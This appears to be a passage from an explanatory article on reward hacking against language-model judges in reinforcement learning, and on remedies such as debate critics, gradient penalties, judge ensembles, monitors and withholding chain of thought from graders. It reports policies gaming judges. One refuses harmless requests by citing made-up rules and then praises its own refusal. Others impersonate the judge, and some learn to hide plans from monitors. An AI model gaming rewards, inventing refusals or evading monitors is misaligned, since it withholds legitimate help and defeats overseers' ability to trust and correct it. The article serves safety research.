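No policy exploited xVerify, one of the first four judges, in any run. It has only half a billion parameters, far fewer than some of the judges that policies did exploit, but it accepted each of the 14 flaws on at most 0.4% of problems. At that rate, even a flaw that appeared in 4% of responses would be rewarded only about 0.04 times a step, or once every 24 steps. The three control runs used the most vulnerable judge, but they also ended without exploitation because the policy hardly ever produced the flaws.

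These results cover one small policy, math problems with integer answers, and flaws that researchers already knew about. A larger policy might find other flaws, including some that xVerify would accept. Lyu and colleagues deliberately put the flaws into the policy, so their experiments show which of several available flaws will spread first, but not how often an ordinary policy would find one.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies did find flaws without such help. In 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, training collapsed, mostly onto empty responses that the judge accepted as correct.

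### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a 120-billion-parameter model as a gold judge. The gold judge labelled examples for training smaller judges, which then rewarded the policies. It also evaluated the finished policies but never rewarded them.

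Every policy trained with a judge that scored directly ended up reward hacking. Its scores from the training judge climbed towards the maximum, while its scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the reward hacking. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the judge rubrics written by the gold judge.

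When the policy was trained against reasoning judges, its scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of the difference.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
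| 14B, scores directly with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons, did not learn from the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Strong improvement |

The apparent improvement in the last row came from a policy based on Llama 3.1 that had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited a made-up rule against the request, marked its response as finished, and then added a favourable review of its own refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them followed this strategy. The gold judge continued to give high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

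The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of a Gemini baseline about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above several much stronger models. The policies based on two other models did not do as well on this benchmark.

If the gold judge's score is treated as the true reward, this training run contains no reward hacking. The gold judge was held out, but the reasoning judges had learned to imitate its reasoning, so a response that fooled them could well fool it too. Imitation doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled. It more likely shares weaknesses with the gold judge, since both models come from OpenAI, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more of their mistakes. A designer who checks a policy only with other model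 judges may therefore miss a failure that would be obvious to anyone who read a few of the policy's responses.

### Misapplied criteria and missing ones

Rubrics make it easier to locate such failures because the judge gives a verdict on each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues distinguish between a judge that misapplies a criterion and a rubric that omits something people wanted.

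In the earlier example about a baby's fever, the rubric requires the answer to tell the parent to get medical help today. A judge misapplies this criterion if it gives credit to an answer that merely mentions doctors. But an answer could meet every criterion and also recommend a dangerous dose of medicine. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give that answer full marks, because the rubric has no criterion about doses.

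Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. They then compared the judge's verdicts with those of a panel: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and measured how many of these credits the panel unanimously rejected:

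$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it now but didn't at the last check, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. A rate of 39% means the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, measured by weight.

| Questions | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
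|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy's reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. The same split appeared on an outside health benchmark, where the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other policy was still improving when training ended.

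The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge only partly made up for what the rubrics left out. When panel members judged without the rubric, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one. On medical questions, panel members who had the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel members preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training made the answers about one point more complete, but about 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 points less relevant and almost 3 points less concise.

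The rubrics put 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid. It is easy to list the facts an answer should mention, but nearly impossible to list every way it could be wrong or long-winded. After training, the policy met more of the criteria for what to include (up from 28% to 43%) and slightly fewer of the criteria for what to avoid. This is consistent with the policy gaining reward by adding material, though Mahmoud and colleagues note that they haven't shown cause and effect.

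The comparison also relies on a panel of model judges for the final verdict. Human experts broadly agreed with the panel on individual criteria, but that is weaker evidence about its overall preferences. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. As training succeeds, this gap should shrink, because the policy no longer needs to see the rubric to follow it. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the middle of training, when the panel's scores peaked, even though the reward kept rising. However, a policy that follows an incomplete rubric very well would pass this test, so the test can't detect what the rubric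 leaves out.

### Judges without a reference answer

A judge has the least information when it has no reference answer or rubric. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model that judges its own answers. The model wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem, accepted or rejected each one, and was then trained to prefer the accepted answers. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by using a format that left it no room to reason.

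After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, measured with an answer key withheld from the judge, stayed at about 20%. This inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same, so rewarding the judge's approval must have caused it.

The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple limit. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then the gap is

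$$(1-a)f - am \le 1-a.$$

When a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and here it came within a few points of that. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84%, which limited the possible overstatement to about 16 points, and the actual overstatement was under 9. On a test of common misconceptions, where the policy's accuracy was 89%, the judge did not overstate it.

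The wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. In one run, a Gemma judge accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, and the rate for a larger model from the policy's own family rose from 57% to 77%. When three judges from different families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of them. Training against all three at once made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy them together.

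Zhou had success with one change, making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The false-positive rate fell to about 1%, from 72% when the judge was only told to recalculate. The judge could solve most of the problems, but seeing a finished answer had evidently led it to agree. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy was rewarded only if the two answers matched. The judge then accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training.

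This remedy requires a judge that can do the task. In a programming test, it made the smallest judge slightly less reliable, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The remedy also requires answers that can be matched exactly. Good letters can differ from one another, for example, so a judge couldn't reject a letter for differing from its own.

### Is every judge eventually exploited?

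The reasoning-judge study is the strongest evidence that it is. Every judge in its main experiments gave high scores to policies that had learned to exploit it, and the best judges led to the most elaborate deception. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a flaw, the policy soon found another, which also supports this view.

Policies trained against a judge don't always learn to exploit its errors. No policy exploited xVerify, and two of the eight biases injected in CHERRL went unused. The strong rubric judge made mistakes throughout training, but they didn't become more frequent. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, two of five runs showed no inflation. In a programming study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty tests rewarded some wrong programs, but these rewards didn't grow over 800 steps.

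The length of training affects how much weight these exceptions deserve. The runs against xVerify lasted 300 steps, while one bias in CHERRL took hold after 478 steps and the deceptive refusals took at least 700. The evidence on both sides also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

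Still, longer training won't make every flaw spread. Under GRPO, a flaw becomes more common only if the judge accepts responses containing it more often than the policy's average response to the same prompt. If the judge accepts those responses less often than honest ones, the flaw becomes rarer, however long training continues.

The floor-clearing robot's judge from the earlier example passes 90% of clean attempts and 20% of those with visible breakage, so the average pass rate is 55% when half of all attempts are clean. If attempts with the pieces swept under the sofa pass 90% of the time, sweeping becomes more common. If a second camera cuts this to 30%, sweeping passes less often than the average attempt and should die out, even though the judge still wrongly passes it 30% of the time. But in a room so cluttered that only 5% of attempts are clean, the average pass rate is about 24%, and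 training with the same judge and cameras would teach the robot to hide the pieces.

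## Keeping a judge accurate during training

A second camera helps the judge detect hidden breakage by giving it more information about each attempt. Designers can also limit how strongly training pushes the policy towards the judge's approval, use several judges, or keep some evidence out of the reward. They can combine these remedies, but each has drawbacks and leaves some errors uncorrected.

### A critic that argues against the policy

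A judge may miss a flaw that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. In *debate*, a second model tries to point out flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The problems had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results and never showed to the judge.

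Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short argument against it. The critic is the same model as the policy, with a different prompt.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a share $v$ of the votes accepts the answer, the solution earns $v$ and the critique earns $1-v$. Training then updates the shared model on both roles.

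A solution accepted in six of the eight votes earns 0.75, and the critique earns 0.25. After training, designers keep only the ability to write solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic may therefore argue unfairly, or even lie, as long as the solutions get better.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of training.

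| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the known answers with a judge cost 4.67 percentage points at the peak, and adding a critic won back 2.11 of them:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

Two points is a modest gain, about one extra problem in 50. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They ran the baseline three times, debate four times and training on known answers once.

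The difference after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was added. A designer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

### How the judge's accuracy changed

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

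$$(a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $b$ is its false-positive rate, $p$ is the share of solutions that are right, and $q$ is the share of solutions that the judge accepts. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the ordinary correlation between the verdict and the truth. The same correlation sets Dorner and colleagues' limit on how many human labels a judge can save.

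Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. Later in training, 70 solutions are still right, but the judge accepts 69 of them and 27 of the wrong ones. The coefficient has fallen to 0.20, although the judge now accepts 96% of solutions, up from 72%.

The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the policy did not develop the same behaviors, though it still took shortcuts. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

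### The critic can exploit the judge too

In preliminary experiments, the judge favoured long text, so the critic wrote longer and longer arguments until it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. This is to be expected, because a critic that wins whether or not the solution is right gives the policy no incentive to solve the problem.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. The limits worked, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

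Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because confirming a solution earns almost nothing under a reward of $1-v$. Much of what it wrote nitpicked the wording of the problem.

A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the difficulty lies in convincing the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic's arguments may have changed the judge's verdict too rarely, or the judge's votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

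Debate helped most when the judge was weak. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, adding a critic improved its accuracy, and letting the policy reply to the critic improved it further. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. Two simpler methods failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it score them one at a time. A critic that didn't train alongside the policy was no better than having no critic.

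Debate makes training slower and more complicated. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because a critic can point to a step and the judge can check it. Suppose instead that a critic claims the floor-clearing robot swept broken pieces under the sofa. If two seconds of the video show this, the critic can point the judge to them. If no camera recorded it, the judge can't tell a true accusation from a false one and will penalize careful attempts as much as careless ones. Debate can help a judge make better use of the evidence it has, but neither the critic nor the judge can learn from an argument whether this owner minds breakage.

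### Limiting how strongly training pushes

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. It also failed to prevent reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments with judges that scored directly.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose penalising something else. Let $J(\phi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$. Its gradient, $\nabla J(\phi)$, gives the rate at which the reward changes as each parameter changes. *Gradient regularisation* trains the policy to maximise

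$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy may move as far as it likes from its starting point, but training favours places where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward.

Many flaws in a judge may be narrow. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer 1 point out of 5, but gives the same answer 5 points if it contains some extra brackets. Brackets don't make an answer more correct, so the 5 is a mistake. A policy that exploits this mistake is at a sharp peak in reward, because if a slight change to the policy removes the brackets, the score drops from 5 to 1.

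Ackermann and colleagues make this precise for pairs of similar responses. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $D$, but the proxy's scores for them differ by more than some larger amount $K$ in a share $P$ of the pairs the policy produces. The proxy's loss when it predicts preferences then exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(D)\big)^2 P.$$

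With $K = 2$, $D = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.013. The bound is small, but it grows in proportion to the share of such pairs. Sharp differences imply that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them can also be wrong. The full argument assumes actions that vary continuously, like a robot's joint angles, so for language models it is more a motivation than a proof.

The method adds little computing time. The algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to estimate the penalty's effect. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

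### An experiment with a small judge

Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The judge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, received the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also trained the two models with a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format.

| Policy size and reward | Before training | No penalty | Penalty for moving away | Gradient penalty |
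|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Training against the judge with no penalty almost destroyed the larger policy, even though the judge only had to compare two answers. Policies learned to cause errors in its judgments by using excessive brackets and formatting tags. The gradient penalty worked best in every reported comparison, but it didn't make the judge as good as a fixed rule. The smaller policy reached 41.0% with the judge and the gradient penalty, compared with 52.1% with the fixed rule and no penalty.

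The smaller policy's figures are averages of three runs, while those for the larger policy have no reported spread. The method also beat the usual penalty on general instructions. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, it won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 52.8% for the penalty. That result is weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the finished policies.

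When Ackermann and colleagues trained without a penalty, the gradient grew as reward hacking began, so a designer could monitor it as a warning sign. But a judge may also make broad mistakes, such as scoring every long, confident report highly, whatever its wording. A policy can write these reports without reaching a sharp peak in the reward. The gradient would then stay small, and the penalty might even push the policy toward such reports. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they didn't observe it in their experiments.

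### Several judges and cautious scores

The eight votes in the debate study all came from one judge, so averaging them removed random variation but none of the judge's consistent mistakes. An *ensemble* uses different judges, in the hope that some will notice what others miss.

Averaging the judges' scores can waste this advantage. Suppose three judges give a careful attempt scores of 7, 7 and 7, and give an attempt with hidden breakage 9, 9 and 3 because only one of them spots the problem. Both attempts average 7. A *cautious* score lowers the reward when the judges disagree, for example by using

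$$\bar s - k \cdot \mathrm{sd}(s_1, \dots, s_n),$$

the average minus $k$ standard deviations. With $k=1$, the careful attempt keeps its 7 and the other falls to about 4.2. A designer could also take the lowest score, which is 3. If the third judge misses the breakage as well, however, the scores are 9, 9 and 9, and no formula for combining them will help.

How often all the judges accept the same wrong answer depends on how correlated their mistakes are. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.8% of them. At an error correlation of 0.6, the jury model described earlier gives 11%. These are the rates before training, which then rewards the policy for producing more of the wrong answers that all three accept.

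Requiring all three judges to accept an answer also means rejecting some good ones. If each judge accepts 80% of right answers, all three accept only 51% when their mistakes are independent, or 70% at the same correlation. A judge may well fail to understand an unusual but excellent answer, so a cautious reward tends to teach the policy to give conventional answers.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide some evidence that judges from different companies can fail together. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a judge that penalised signs of reward hacking. In three runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in training, lost 30% to 34% on the same responses. An ensemble of all four would probably have lost much of its accuracy too. Wong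 and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate, but Zhou's policies likewise learned to satisfy three judges at once.

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for judging by the number of judges. But even outside the reward, the designer can use the judges' disagreements to decide which cases to send to a person.

### Penalising or filtering suspected reward hacking

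The judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments was a *monitor*, a model that looks for reward hacking instead of scoring the quality of the work. Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward of each response the monitor flags, or they can *filter* flagged responses out of training.

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one problem, and each program that passes the tests earns 3 points. Two programs solve the problem, one cheats the tests and five fail. The average reward is 1.125, so the cheating program is 1.875 above average, and training makes cheating more common. With a penalty of 3, the cheating program's reward drops to 0, which is below the new average of 0.75, so training makes cheating rarer. Filtering removes the cheating program, so that program has no effect and training learns from the other seven.

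Penalties are stronger than filtering, but they do more damage when the monitor is wrong. If the monitor flags an honest solution, a penalty teaches the policy to avoid solving the problem, whereas filtering only discards a good example. With heavy filtering, though, the cheating programs the monitor misses make up a larger share of the remaining examples.

Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how hard the problems are. In Wong and colleagues' main environment, a response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns on average

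$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, so honesty earns

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

By the same arithmetic, if honest attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, they would earn 0.5 on average, less than cheating. This fits their finding that, without a monitor, the policy learned to cheat in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set.

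Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds. They also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. However designers use a real monitor, the policy can learn to evade it instead of giving up cheating.

The more a penalty dominated the reward, the fewer runs ended in cheating (correlation −0.65). But when the penalty was twice the usual size and grew with the monitor's suspicion score, the policy stopped producing useful answers in 40% of runs. Filtering worked better for *probes*, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity, but brought no benefit when the monitor was a language model that read the policy's answers.

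Better design made a large difference in other settings. In one, the policy got more reward by filling biographies with invented facts. A simple judge monitor had no effect, but a more capable judge with a lower threshold for flagging, together with easier examples, cut the rate of reward hacking by 86 percentage points. On medical questions, similar changes reduced sycophancy to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, without reducing performance.

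A monitor has to read every response, and a low threshold makes it flag honest work more often. Monitors also protect mainly against behaviour that someone has thought to describe. Wong and colleagues knew the loophole in each of their environments, which made it much easier to check whether a monitor had worked.

### Evidence to leave out of the reward

A designer can protect some sources of evidence from reward hacking by not using them in the reward. But the policy then learns nothing from them directly, even when they are more accurate than the judge.

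A held-out judge is the simplest case. For tasks without answer keys, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and measuring the result with a more powerful judge. Using a separate judge protects against flaws peculiar to the training judge, but the drops that Wong and colleagues found in their held-out judges show that it protects much less against flaws both judges share.

A held-out judge also loses some independence each time a designer acts on its scores. Suppose 20 policies are equally good, and the judge's errors in scoring them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer will look about 3.7 points better than it is. If the designer keeps that policy, changes it slightly and repeats the process, selection will gradually favor policies that exploit the judge's errors, as training against the judge would. A designer can limit this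 by consulting the judge rarely, or by keeping a second one for the final test.

People can catch mistakes that all the models share. Auditing a random sample works well when a mistake is common. If 1% of responses contain it, a person who reads 300 responses has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 26%. These figures assume that the reader would recognise the mistake, which is hard when the policy has learned to be persuasive. Reading also takes time, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They therefore expect people to write the rules of a debate and audit the results instead of judging each attempt.

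Outside auditors may find things that a company's own staff overlook or would rather not report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 that give four organisations access to model checkpoints, training data and staff, as each assessment requires. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to publish a report on what training gave the models an incentive to do. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may also ask for confidential material to be removed from the reports.

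### Why graders should not read the policy's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. For example, if the floor-clearing robot's policy writes "push the pieces under the sofa before the camera turns", a monitor that reads the reasoning can raise an alarm even if the final pictures look perfect.

Suppose the judge that sets the reward also reads this sentence and gives the attempt a low score. The policy could improve its score by handling the vase more carefully, or by hiding the pieces without writing down the plan. Training reinforces either change. If the policy learns the second, the robot still breaks things and the designer has lost the best evidence of it.

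OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend manual review of training data and live monitoring that can pause a run. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and again before deployment.

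Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from graders takes care in a large training system. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally read the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. In an outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor.

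Under this rule, the grader sees only the answer, so it can't distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess. Training the policy to make its answers look innocent may still affect its reasoning, because the same network writes both.

### Finding out what a reward favours

Measuring exposure before training can show which known flaws are likely to spread, but a designer also needs to find flaws that nobody has listed. One approach is to change a response in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether its score moves. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) use this approach in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* to separate the effect of features such as formatting from the effect of content. On 1,200 examples labelled by people, their test found 78.6% of the cases in which a language model was gaming its judge, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. The test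 still depends on someone choosing which changes to try.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start from the policy's behaviour instead. Their system, Obj-Disco, takes copies of a policy saved at different points in training and tries to explain the reward as a combination of a few plainly worded objectives:

$$r(x,y) \approx \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

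Each $r_i$ is a language model's score for one objective, such as "increase response length", and $w_i$ is its weight. The combination can also take a more complicated form. Obj-Disco builds it up one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts on which the current list of objectives predicts the reward badly.
2. A language model reads the responses to these prompts from successive copies of the policy and proposes objectives that describe how they changed.
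3. The system picks the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
4. It keeps this objective only if other models can score it consistently from its description and its average score follows a smooth trend over training.

In the earlier example, a judge added 3 points when the robot's report sounded confident. Obj-Disco might first propose the objective "describe more cleared items", which would explain a good part of the reward. The largest remaining errors would then be on confident reports. A model that read those reports in order could detect the change in tone and propose it as the next objective.

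Chen and colleagues tested the discovered objectives by training new policies on them. These policies earned more than 90% as much of the original reward as policies trained on it directly. This is good evidence that Obj-Disco finds a reward's main objectives, but it could miss an objective with a small weight and the figure would hardly change.

An objective can matter a lot even if its weight is small. In a case study, Chen and colleagues examined an open reward model built to encourage helpfulness. In one trial, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.27 to longer responses and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". It found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1%, and asking a model to suggest objectives from a random sample never found one. A designer who ran Obj-Disco once would have a roughly 40%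 chance of missing the problem.

Obj-Disco's results were only moderately informative to people. When shown example responses chosen by the method, they identified the right objective out of four 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for randomly chosen examples. The method also takes a lot of computation. It relies on language models to propose and score the objectives, so it may miss what those models tend to overlook.

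Obj-Disco works on a policy that has already been trained, so it can't prevent reward hacking in that run, but a designer can change the reward before the next run. Someone also has to decide which objectives are unwanted, because the list of objectives doesn't show whether a preference for longer answers is a flaw in the judge or what the principal asked for.

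## Whether understanding intent solves the problem of specifying it

A designer who lets a language model judge the floor-clearing robot no longer has to write down everything that counts as damage. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models' ability to make such judgments should change people's minds about how hard it is to build safe AI. He addressed the essay to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

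### Barnett's argument

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates how hard it is to state a goal. Someone whose elderly mother is in a burning building asks a wish-granting device to move her away from it. The device could satisfy this request by blowing up the building. To rule that out, the wish would have to mention her life, her health and many other things the wisher cares about but would never think to list.

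Barnett calls the task of turning all this into a usable function the *value identification problem*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models such as GPT-4 judge ordinary moral and practical cases about as well as an average person.
2. They give these judgements on request, so designers can use a model as a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns its value.
3. They also generally carry out instructions in the sense the user intended.
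4. MIRI's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to write, and had treated this as a major reason to expect that making AI safe would be hard.
5. The task of writing down human values is therefore much easier than they had feared, and they should become somewhat more optimistic.

Barnett thinks current models are on the way to an adequate solution, where "adequate" means about as good as humans, but he accepts that they have not completely solved the problem. He does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI ever expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

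Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI as evidence for premise 4. Soares retold the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey's instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else he wants. Soares called the story a fairly realistic picture of AI. He also distinguished specifying an objective from making a system pursue it, and Barnett concludes that MIRI expected both to be difficult.

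### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

MIRI's researchers replied that they had always expected a capable system to understand what humans want. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" describes a superintelligent system that knows what its programmers meant but acts on the goals they gave it. The programmers can't ask the system how to write its goals, because they have to write them before it exists.

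Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in the comments on Barnett's post, writing that it is straightforward in theory to get something into an AI's predictions but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because designers have to put all of it into the preferences, using methods that are unreliable even for simple goals. He compared progress in understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but do little to make it possible.

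Barnett objected that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was answering. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, which would make its knowledge useless to a designer. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, and Barnett thinks this is what MIRI had expected to be difficult. He also reads Bensinger's essay differently, as a warning about a badly written objective, because the genie in it faithfully pursues its stated objective and ignores only what the programmers meant.

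The timing of AI progress partly supports Barnett. He suspects that MIRI expected AI to master language only just before it became dangerously capable, too late to use that skill for safety. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early. Bensinger's point about the unfinished genie is therefore weaker than it was in 2013, because designers now have language models that can judge ordinary cases competently before anyone has built a superintelligence.

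One commenter framed the disagreement in terms of information. Human values are complex, so a goal is extremely unlikely to match them by accident, but a short piece of code can now ask a language model what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side. A critic replied that code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system and follow the system's reasoning. This answers the practical objection well, but the system still has to act on the model's answers.

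Much of the dispute is about what MIRI's researchers used to believe, though Barnett himself says their current arguments matter far more. Looking back a year later, he left out the history and restated his main idea as a version of premise 3. He wrote that many people had worried an AI would follow a flawed instruction to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

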